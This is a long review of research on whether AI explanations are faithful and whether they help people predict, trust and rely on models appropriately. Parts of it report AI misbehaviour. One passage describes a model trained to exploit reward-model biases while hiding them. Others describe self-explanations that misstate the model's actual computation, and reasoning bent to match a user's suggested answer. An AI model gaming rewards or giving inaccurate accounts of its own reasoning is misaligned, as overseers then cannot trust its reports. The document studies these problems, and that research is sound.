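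A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have information about themselves that outsiders can't see. But the same weights produce both the decision and the explanation, so the two may reflect the same tendencies without the model inspecting its own workings.

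Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. The explanation was clear but didn't mention the victims' gender, which had determined the choice.

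### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 is an example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, built from "features", internal patterns that often correspond to something people recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

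The trace shows the two parallel paths in more detail:

1. One path works with approximate sizes. It treats the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
2. The other path works with last digits. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and features that act like a memorised addition table indicate that the sum ends in 5.
3. The results combine. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

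The researchers traced the answer again in the conversation where Claude described the school method, and found the same features as before.

Claude's account is partly right, since both methods use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, but its claim to have carried the 1 is false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process in which training adjusted its weights.

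Someone who believed Claude's account would still predict its answers to other sums correctly, because the school method and the two paths normally give the same result. But the account wouldn't help an engineer find and repair the part of the network that does the adding.

The researchers also found a case where Claude's written reasoning matched its computation and one where it didn't. When a problem required the square root of 64, the trace contained the step that Claude wrote down. In a harder problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In the square root problem, Claude arrived at 8 whatever the user suggested.

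### Checking the trace

A researcher's trace of a network is also an explanation, so it can be wrong. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides mechanistic interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it. Observation can show that a pattern appears whenever the network gives a certain answer, but researchers have to change the pattern to find out whether the network uses it.

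Lindsey and colleagues needed such a check because their traces come from the substitute and might not be true of Claude. One trace, for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suggested that Claude first identifies Texas and then finds its capital, Austin. If so, changing the middle step should change the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas in Claude itself and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

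The researchers tested the addition features in an unexpected setting, where Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 plus 9 does.

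Tracing can also reveal something a model doesn't disclose. Researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and penalised it for mentioning them. One bias favoured poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 cases when the same short text appeared outside a conversation. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and an auditor who didn't know a model's hidden goal would have a harder job.

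Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the agreement between their traces and their interventions follows automatically from how the interventions work, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's final output. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic adds that the method captures only part of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand a single trace.

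This is why Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, warn of false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception, even though one could be in the other 70%. A team might also remove a harmful mechanism without noticing that another part of the network can do the same job, or overlook a feature because its label sounds harmless.

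Careful explanations can be incomplete too. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A second team proposed a different explanation in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both had missed something. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and combine their findings with tests of its behaviour. They would also want the imagined team to limit its claim to the parts it searched and not conclude that the whole model is free of deceptive mechanisms.

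### Asking a model about its own state

If models could report accurately on what happens inside them, researchers would need to do much less tracing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests this by planting a concept in a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything. The researchers know what they planted, so they can check the answer. In one trial described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they planted the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Models succeed in only some trials, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

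*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the model may be detecting only that something is unusual. If the only unusual trials are those in which researchers interfered, a correct answer can't show whether the model recognised the interference or just noticed something unusual.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had a model read nine short sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them, and then asked it which one. A fully pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

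The researchers also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's internal activity, and it was right 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were no better than guessing, so the information was in the model before its answers reflected it. Even before any training, with random weights, the classifier reached 37.2%.

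Rubin and colleagues conclude that the alteration leaves a trace that is easy to read, so a model can succeed at the task without any general ability to examine its own computation. Accuracy also depended on which layer they altered, dropping to 37.7% when they changed a slightly later layer of the same model.

None of this rules out introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an alteration to its internal state and where it locates the alteration, which is evidence that these reports depend on that state. This dependence may be less useful for questions about mood or attitude. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that altering a model's internal state changed its self-ratings in the expected direction, but that a rating was often more closely associated with a different state than with the one being rated.

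A self-report can also be accurate by coincidence. A model might usually choose cheap flights and say it prefers them, but say so only because its training data described it that way. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore reserves the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and causally connected to the behaviour. It proposes a test of whether the report and the behaviour share an internal cause, and tries it on 32 pairs of specially trained models.

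### Tests without readers

The main measurements in these experiments involved no human readers. Language models judged whether the chains of thought in Young's study acknowledged the hints, and they also made the predictions in Mayne and colleagues' study. An explanation that helps one model predict another might not help a doctor, who reads differently and has her own opinions about what causes heart disease.

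A faithful explanation may also go unread. One of the models that Young tested produced chains of thought with a median length of 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), and a busy reader could easily miss the one sentence that mentions the hint. The tests also don't measure how convincing a false explanation is. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 would probably convince most people who learned addition at school, because they would have done the sum that way themselves.

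## Experiments on whether people understand

Researchers usually test what people gain from a model or an explanation by asking them to predict the model's output, decide when to follow it, or catch its mistakes. Many also ask people how well they think they understand, and the answers often don't match how well they perform.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. They could always see eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway.

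Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people had a model that used two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight. Some saw the formula, and others saw a black box that gave only a price. In the two-input formula, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000. All four versions predicted the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour on those apartments had to come from the presentation. A fifth group had no model.

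In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's answers. Those who saw the eight-input formula were worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The eight-input model might well pass Lipton's test of simulatability, because anyone with a calculator could have worked out its answer exactly, but showing people the formula made the model harder to predict.

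Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better by following it. The group with the two-input formula followed it no more closely than the group with the eight-input black box. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between these groups, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

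The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula valued it at $638,000 more than a 788-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. People who had a model priced it higher, on average, than people without one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who didn't, so they corrected the mistake less.

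### Why the formula did not help

A model's formula directly helps people predict its output, which requires reproducing its calculation, including any faults. To catch a fault, they have to compare the output with something the model leaves out, such as the fact that few buyers want three bathrooms with one bedroom, and the formula doesn't directly help with that.

That explains why the formula might not help people catch mistakes, but not why it made them worse at catching them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of numbers may distract people from an odd layout. They also suggest that people may anchor on their guess of the model's output, meaning that the guess pulls their own estimate towards it. People with the two-input formula guessed the inflated price fairly accurately. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout,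 so they guessed too low, which may have protected them by anchoring their own estimates to a lower price.

The later experiments help to separate these reasons.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing a formula make people correct the three-bathroom error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No clear difference |
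| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's output; half saw a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning; no clear difference with it |

In the fourth experiment nobody had a guess of the model's output to anchor on, yet without the warning, people who saw the formula still corrected the model less. This favours the attention explanation. But people who got the warning were also asked to take the unusual layout into account, so the warning's effect doesn't prove that people had missed the layout without it. Some may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted $350,000 for each because a visible formula looked well reasoned.

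Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that people's behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. Their results make that hard to measure with a single score. People shown the two-input formula were better at predicting the model's output than people shown the alternatives, but they were no better at following the model and worse at correcting its mistakes.

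### Predicting a model from its explanations

A linear formula fits on a screen, but users of a neural network usually have to rely on post-hoc explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether such explanations make a network's outputs easier to predict. The two tasks were classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and classifying people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

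The 32 participants were students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the network's verdicts and predicted its verdicts on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and its verdict, and predicted the verdict on an altered version, first without an explanation of the original verdict and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the network was wrong about half of them, which meant students couldn't score well just by classifying the cases correctly.

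Two of the five kinds of explanation produced a clear gain in at least one setting. LIME, which lists influential inputs and their weights, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Showing a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by almost 10 points, from 63%. Combining several methods in one explanation produced no clear gain.

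The margins of error were about nine points either way for the two successes and often wider for the rest, so some of the other methods may have helped too. The two successes may also be partly due to chance, because the researchers made 20 comparisons, and on average one in 20 would look significant even if no explanation had any effect. No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so it is unknown how much people gained from practice alone.

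An explanation can leave out what people need to predict a model's verdict on an altered input. In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor, which looks for words that make the verdict very likely, picked out only "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the verdict on a version that replaced this word with "teary" and changed two others. Without "bittersweet", Anchor's explanation no longer applied. Across all the explanation methods, students got only 7 of 13 predictions about this sentence right.

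The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its verdict. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings, although they didn't clearly help. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was similar. The ratings may have been weakly related to accuracy or unrelated to it, but a developer could not have used them to choose the explanation that worked.

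### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists had already measured the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate their own understanding. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

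In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total. The illusion may arise partly because people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works often just wants to connect a phone to it.

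A fall in ratings is hard to interpret, however. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people may become more modest in general without finding a particular gap in what they know.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among readers of AI explanations. They showed 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 crowd workers a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP scores, which estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. They observed how people without technical training used these scores to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

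Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such generalising is risky with SHAP, so the participants may have been right to lower their ratings. But a lower rating shows only that people changed their minds about how much they understood. Finding out which rating was more accurate requires a separate test of their knowledge.

AI systems that answer questions may strengthen the illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they consider the source authoritative.

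### When a language model explains itself

A language model's explanation often contains a general claim that readers can apply to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use the term *counterfactual simulatability* for how well an explanation lets readers predict the model's answers to other questions. They measure it by *precision*, the share of readers' predictions that match the model's actual answers, and *generality*, the variety of questions for which the explanation lets readers make a prediction.

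In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there. But when asked, GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% and the older GPT-3.5's about 77%, compared with about 50% by chance. The readers, who had passed an exam in the task, reported what an explanation logically implied. They set aside questions it didn't settle, which were more than 40% of the total. The score therefore measures whether an explanation's logical implications hold for the model, and a casual reader might draw different ones.

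Plausible explanations were no more precise than implausible ones. The correlation between precision and people's ratings of plausibility was about 0.01 to 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't explain the result. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to help them predict the model's behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as qualities that researchers need to evaluate separately.

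Precision also doesn't measure how well people would have done without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made that comparison with 28 volunteers, who saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance.

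Explanations helped most when the new question depended on a criterion the explanation had stated. But they also misled some volunteers, who abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One noted that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

Language models that took the same kind of test gained much more from explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The models could apparently decline to guess, which would have lowered their scores without explanations and exaggerated the gain. On the questions that people also answered, the model and the people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. This is a reason to be cautious about studies such as Mayne and colleagues', which use language models in place of human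 readers.

### Which sentence led to the next

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 university graduates could tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had influenced a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written the chains of thought while solving easy school maths problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Participants then tried to pick the one influential sentence out of four.

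Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did people who took longer. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% for Qwen-3's.

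In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model's next sentence began with what it should find first. An earlier sentence that repeats the problem's facts, including the 60 metres, is an obvious but wrong choice.

The example also shows a weakness in the test. The length of a sprint is given in the problem, which the model could still read after the deletion. Deleting the sentence that repeats it might therefore change nothing, even if the model had been using that sentence. The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell what deleting a sentence would do, but weaker evidence that they were wrong about what the model used when it had the whole text.

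### Other tasks and other people

Most of these experiments test only functional understanding. Someone refused a loan may need to know whether they have grounds to complain, and being able to predict the bank's next decision would not tell them.

Most of the participants were novices, which suits a study of the public better than one of radiologists or engineers. An estate agent, for example, probably wouldn't need a warning about a third bathroom. But researchers have also found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts, so expertise doesn't always stop people from overrating how well they understand something.

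The sessions were also short. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. A loan officer sees far more cases in a year and can learn from her mistakes. Chatbot users can also ask the chatbot to clarify an explanation, and Chen and colleagues recommend testing explanations in such conversations.

In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did themselves find a fault in their model by reading its formula. They needed apartments that the model would misprice, and they saw that the formula valued every extra bathroom at $350,000, whatever the number of bedrooms. They were looking for a fault and had time to study the formula, while the participants in their first experiment were pricing a series of apartments for a flat fee of $2.50.

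## Experiments on trust and reliance

In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's output were no better at following it when it was right. To learn whether people use a system well, researchers have to record what people do with its advice, because asking people whether they trust it gives different information.

### Measuring trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, in which people rate statements about a system on a scale such as 1 to 5. They measure reliance by counting how often people's final answers match the system's advice, or how often people change their answers to match it. Neither method shows whether people were right to follow the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who have not assessed a system's advice may still trust the system highly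 if it agrees with them.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know the correct answers, and most also ask for the person's own answer before they show her the advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two such measures in 2023:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. It is the share of these in which she switches to the right answer.
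- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where she was right at first and the system was wrong. It is the share of these in which she keeps her right answer.

In this invented example, an emergency doctor checks 200 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. For each one, she records her own diagnosis, sees the network's prediction, and then gives a final diagnosis.

| Doctor's first verdict | Network's verdict | X-rays | Final verdict right |
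|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 160 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 10/25, or 40%. She is fairly good at accepting a correction but often gives up a correct verdict when the network's verdict is wrong.

Simpler measures would not show this. Her final accuracy is 80%, the same as the network's. A colleague who copied the network every time would also score 80%, but with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%. Her final verdict agrees with the network's on 180 X-rays, but on 135 of those she had reached the same verdict before she saw the network's. The two relative measures exclude those 135 because nobody can tell whether she relied on the network for them.

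An older approach, which ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed still use, includes them. It counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. By that measure, the doctor over-relied on 30 of the 40 X-rays that the network got wrong, or 75%, although she had already made 15 of those mistakes by herself. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis give a different formula, which divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of cases where person and system first disagreed. For this doctor the result is 15/65, or 23%. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance rates of 75% and 23% for the same behaviour.

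### What 22 studies found

Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because those measures can't show whether people relied on the system appropriately.

Seven studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no clear effect, and a study could fall into more than one group. Methods that helped included second opinions, explanations set out as logical deductions, and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them answer first. Lists of influential inputs, similar past cases and displays of the system's uncertainty had no effect. Harder tasks and a poor first impression of the system made reliance less appropriate.

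Most of these entries rest on only one or two studies, so the list shows what researchers have tried more than what works. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI system. Raees and Papangelis add that experiments tend to measure a single encounter, so they don't show how reliance changes as people gain experience.

The usual procedure may also affect the results. In twenty of the studies, people answered before they saw the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. A doctor who sees the network's diagnosis along with the X-ray doesn't have to give her own answer first, so she may over-rely on the network more than people did in these experiments.

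### Two meta-analyses

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. Squaring this figure shows that differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results. It is weak on the scale they give, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

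Factors other than explanations also affect trust. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which residents of a Vienna district helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

The results of the 90 studies also varied a good deal. Atf and Lewis deliberately use "trust" to cover both the trust people form after getting all the relevant information and the trust a developer instils by showing them only some of it. A positive correlation could come from either, so it doesn't show that explanations help people trust the right systems.

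Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, examined accuracy instead of trust, combining 33 studies in which people made decisions with a right and a wrong answer. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations, and better than people who had the advice alone by 0.09. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would produce less than one more correct answer in 100.

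Even this estimate of the gain may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or the removal of participants after assignment. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. The kind of explanation made no clear difference.

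Explanations may make people trust AI without helping them to use it, but the two meta-analyses can't establish this. They cover different collections of studies, and a correlation of 0.20 is not on the same scale as a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. Neither analysis compares a person's trust with that same person's accuracy. Haag could not examine the influence of trust because too few of the studies in his analysis had suitable measures of it.

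Neither a rise in trust nor the presence of an explanation is good evidence that people are making better decisions.

An explanation can also greatly change which advice people accept while its average effect on their accuracy is near zero. Suppose people disagree with a system on 200 cases, and each side is right in half of them. If an explanation persuades people to accept the system's advice in ten more cases where it is right and ten more where it is wrong, their accuracy stays the same. Experiments can detect such changes only if they report results for right and wrong advice separately.

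### Explanations that persuade

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They chose an AI system that was about as accurate as the people using it, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. People judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. A person and the system together could do better than either alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

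A false explanation can persuade people too. Lakkaraju and Bastani's 2020 paper *"How do I fool you?"* describes a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which the participants thought such a model should not use. The researchers produced explanations that closely reproduced the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with other facts that correlate with them. Law students who saw these explanations were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw one that mentioned race and gender. This is the reverse of Rudin's example, in which an explanation mentions race although the model never used it. Judged only by the rise in trust, the misleading explanations would count as a success.

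Professional training gives limited protection. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The explanations highlighted the part of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model, which for biased models was irrelevant to the disease.

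| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations should have exposed the bias, but they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have been looking for it. They also saw the cases in an online survey, whereas at a bedside they could have examined the patient or ordered another test.

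### When checking is easy

Vasconcelos and colleagues got a better result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain by being right. Participants had to find the exit from a maze, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The explanation was a line showing the system's route.

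In an easy maze, a line showing the route to the suggested exit made little difference, because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the route. In a hard maze, checking whether the line went through a wall was much quicker than finding the exit unaided, and people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggested exit. People also over-relied less when explanations were easier to check or when a correct answer earned them more money. Raees and Papangelis illustrate the effect of the stakes with someone who checks an AI system's advice more carefully before emailing a boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

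This account may explain why highlighted X-rays helped the clinicians so little. A line through a wall proves that the route is wrong, but a clinician who sees which area influenced a model still has to work out what the area shows and whether it matters, which is much of the work of diagnosis.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on two kinds of problem. The first was a visual puzzle, in which people see a grid of shapes with one panel missing and choose the missing panel from eight options. In a preliminary experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI system's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was about the same (48.8%) with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer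 but rose when they saw the explanation.

In the main experiments, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of support. The AI system was right on six of the ten problems and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues counted how often students chose its answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when it was wrong. They call the second measure recovery.

| Problem | Shown with the AI system's answer | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
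|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

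On the visual puzzles, people who read the explanations accepted most of the right advice but recovered from wrong advice only 16.2% of the time. This makes the explanations look harmful, but the differences in agreement and recovery between the kinds of support were not statistically significant. Comparing the explanations with the probabilities also means comparing two AI systems, because a language model wrote the explanations and a different network supplied the probabilities.

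The 16.2% recovery rate reflects people's skill as well as whether they over-relied on the AI. To recover, they had to solve the puzzle, and students without any AI help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles. Someone who knew the advice was wrong but had to guess among the other seven options would have been right about 14% of the time. The other 83.8% of cases may therefore include people who rejected the wrong advice but chose another wrong answer.

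The LSAT questions gave the opposite result. Participants who saw the language model's explanations had the best agreement, recovery and accuracy, and their accuracy was significantly higher than with any other kind of support. They were the only group to do better than the AI system's own 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument, while readers have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. That fits the maze findings, since a reader can check a written step against the question more easily than a description of shapes against a grid. But the explanations also came from different language models, so the type of problem may not be the whole reason. One weakness of the probabilities on the LSAT questions was that the model often gave a wrong answer a very high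 probability.

Trust ratings would not have identified the best kind of support. On the LSAT questions, people who read the language model's explanations rated their trust at 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for the expert's explanations and 4.00 for the probabilities. These differences were not significant, although accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 72.5%. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference in trust. But the order of the trust ratings also didn't match the order of accuracy, since people trusted the probabilities slightly more than the expert's explanations and were less accurate with them.

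### Lowering trust

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings as a remedy for excessive trust in language models used for health information. Of the five groups, totaling 500 people, one saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other four read a series of cards about either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors. Everyone then went through the same five sample conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

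The risk cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and those about health lowered it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a language model. People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading them than similar people who saw only the disclaimer, while people less inclined to analytical thinking felt less confident.

Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models least reported the most trust and confidence, so some loss of trust was probably justified. But the experiment measured self-reported trust and confidence, not whether people accepted good medical advice and rejected bad advice. A warning could make people trust every answer a little less without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

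Reliance also depends on people's confidence in themselves. In the preliminary experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students whose first answer differed from the AI system's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. A questionnaire about the system alone would not measure this influence.

### One scale with two names

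The confusion between trust and reliance extends to the questionnaires. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and people could open the two documents it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third neither. For each claim, people chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

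People used the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts or how much they trusted the system.

The documents may have mattered more. In a further analysis for a doctoral thesis, Sun, the paper's second author, found that people used the verdict in 50% of the cases where they reported relying on the documents and in 64% of the others. This doesn't prove that reading the documents made people more careful, because those who already doubted a verdict had more reason to read them. Warren and colleagues did find that people who trusted the system less used the documents more.

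After the task, people completed a questionnaire. Warren and colleagues call the questionnaire score "trust" in the system and report a correlation of 0.425 between it and how often a person used the system's verdicts. The thesis reprints the study with the same 208 people, eight claims and correlation, but calls the score "subjective reliance".

The questionnaire has ten statements, and neither name fits all of them:

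- Two concern the system's competence.
- Two concern its honesty.
- Two concern the good intentions behind it.
- Four concern the person's willingness to depend on it, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information" it supplied.

The first six closely match the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account, and the last four are closer to trust itself. None of the ten records what anyone did, so even "subjective reliance" is a misleading name.

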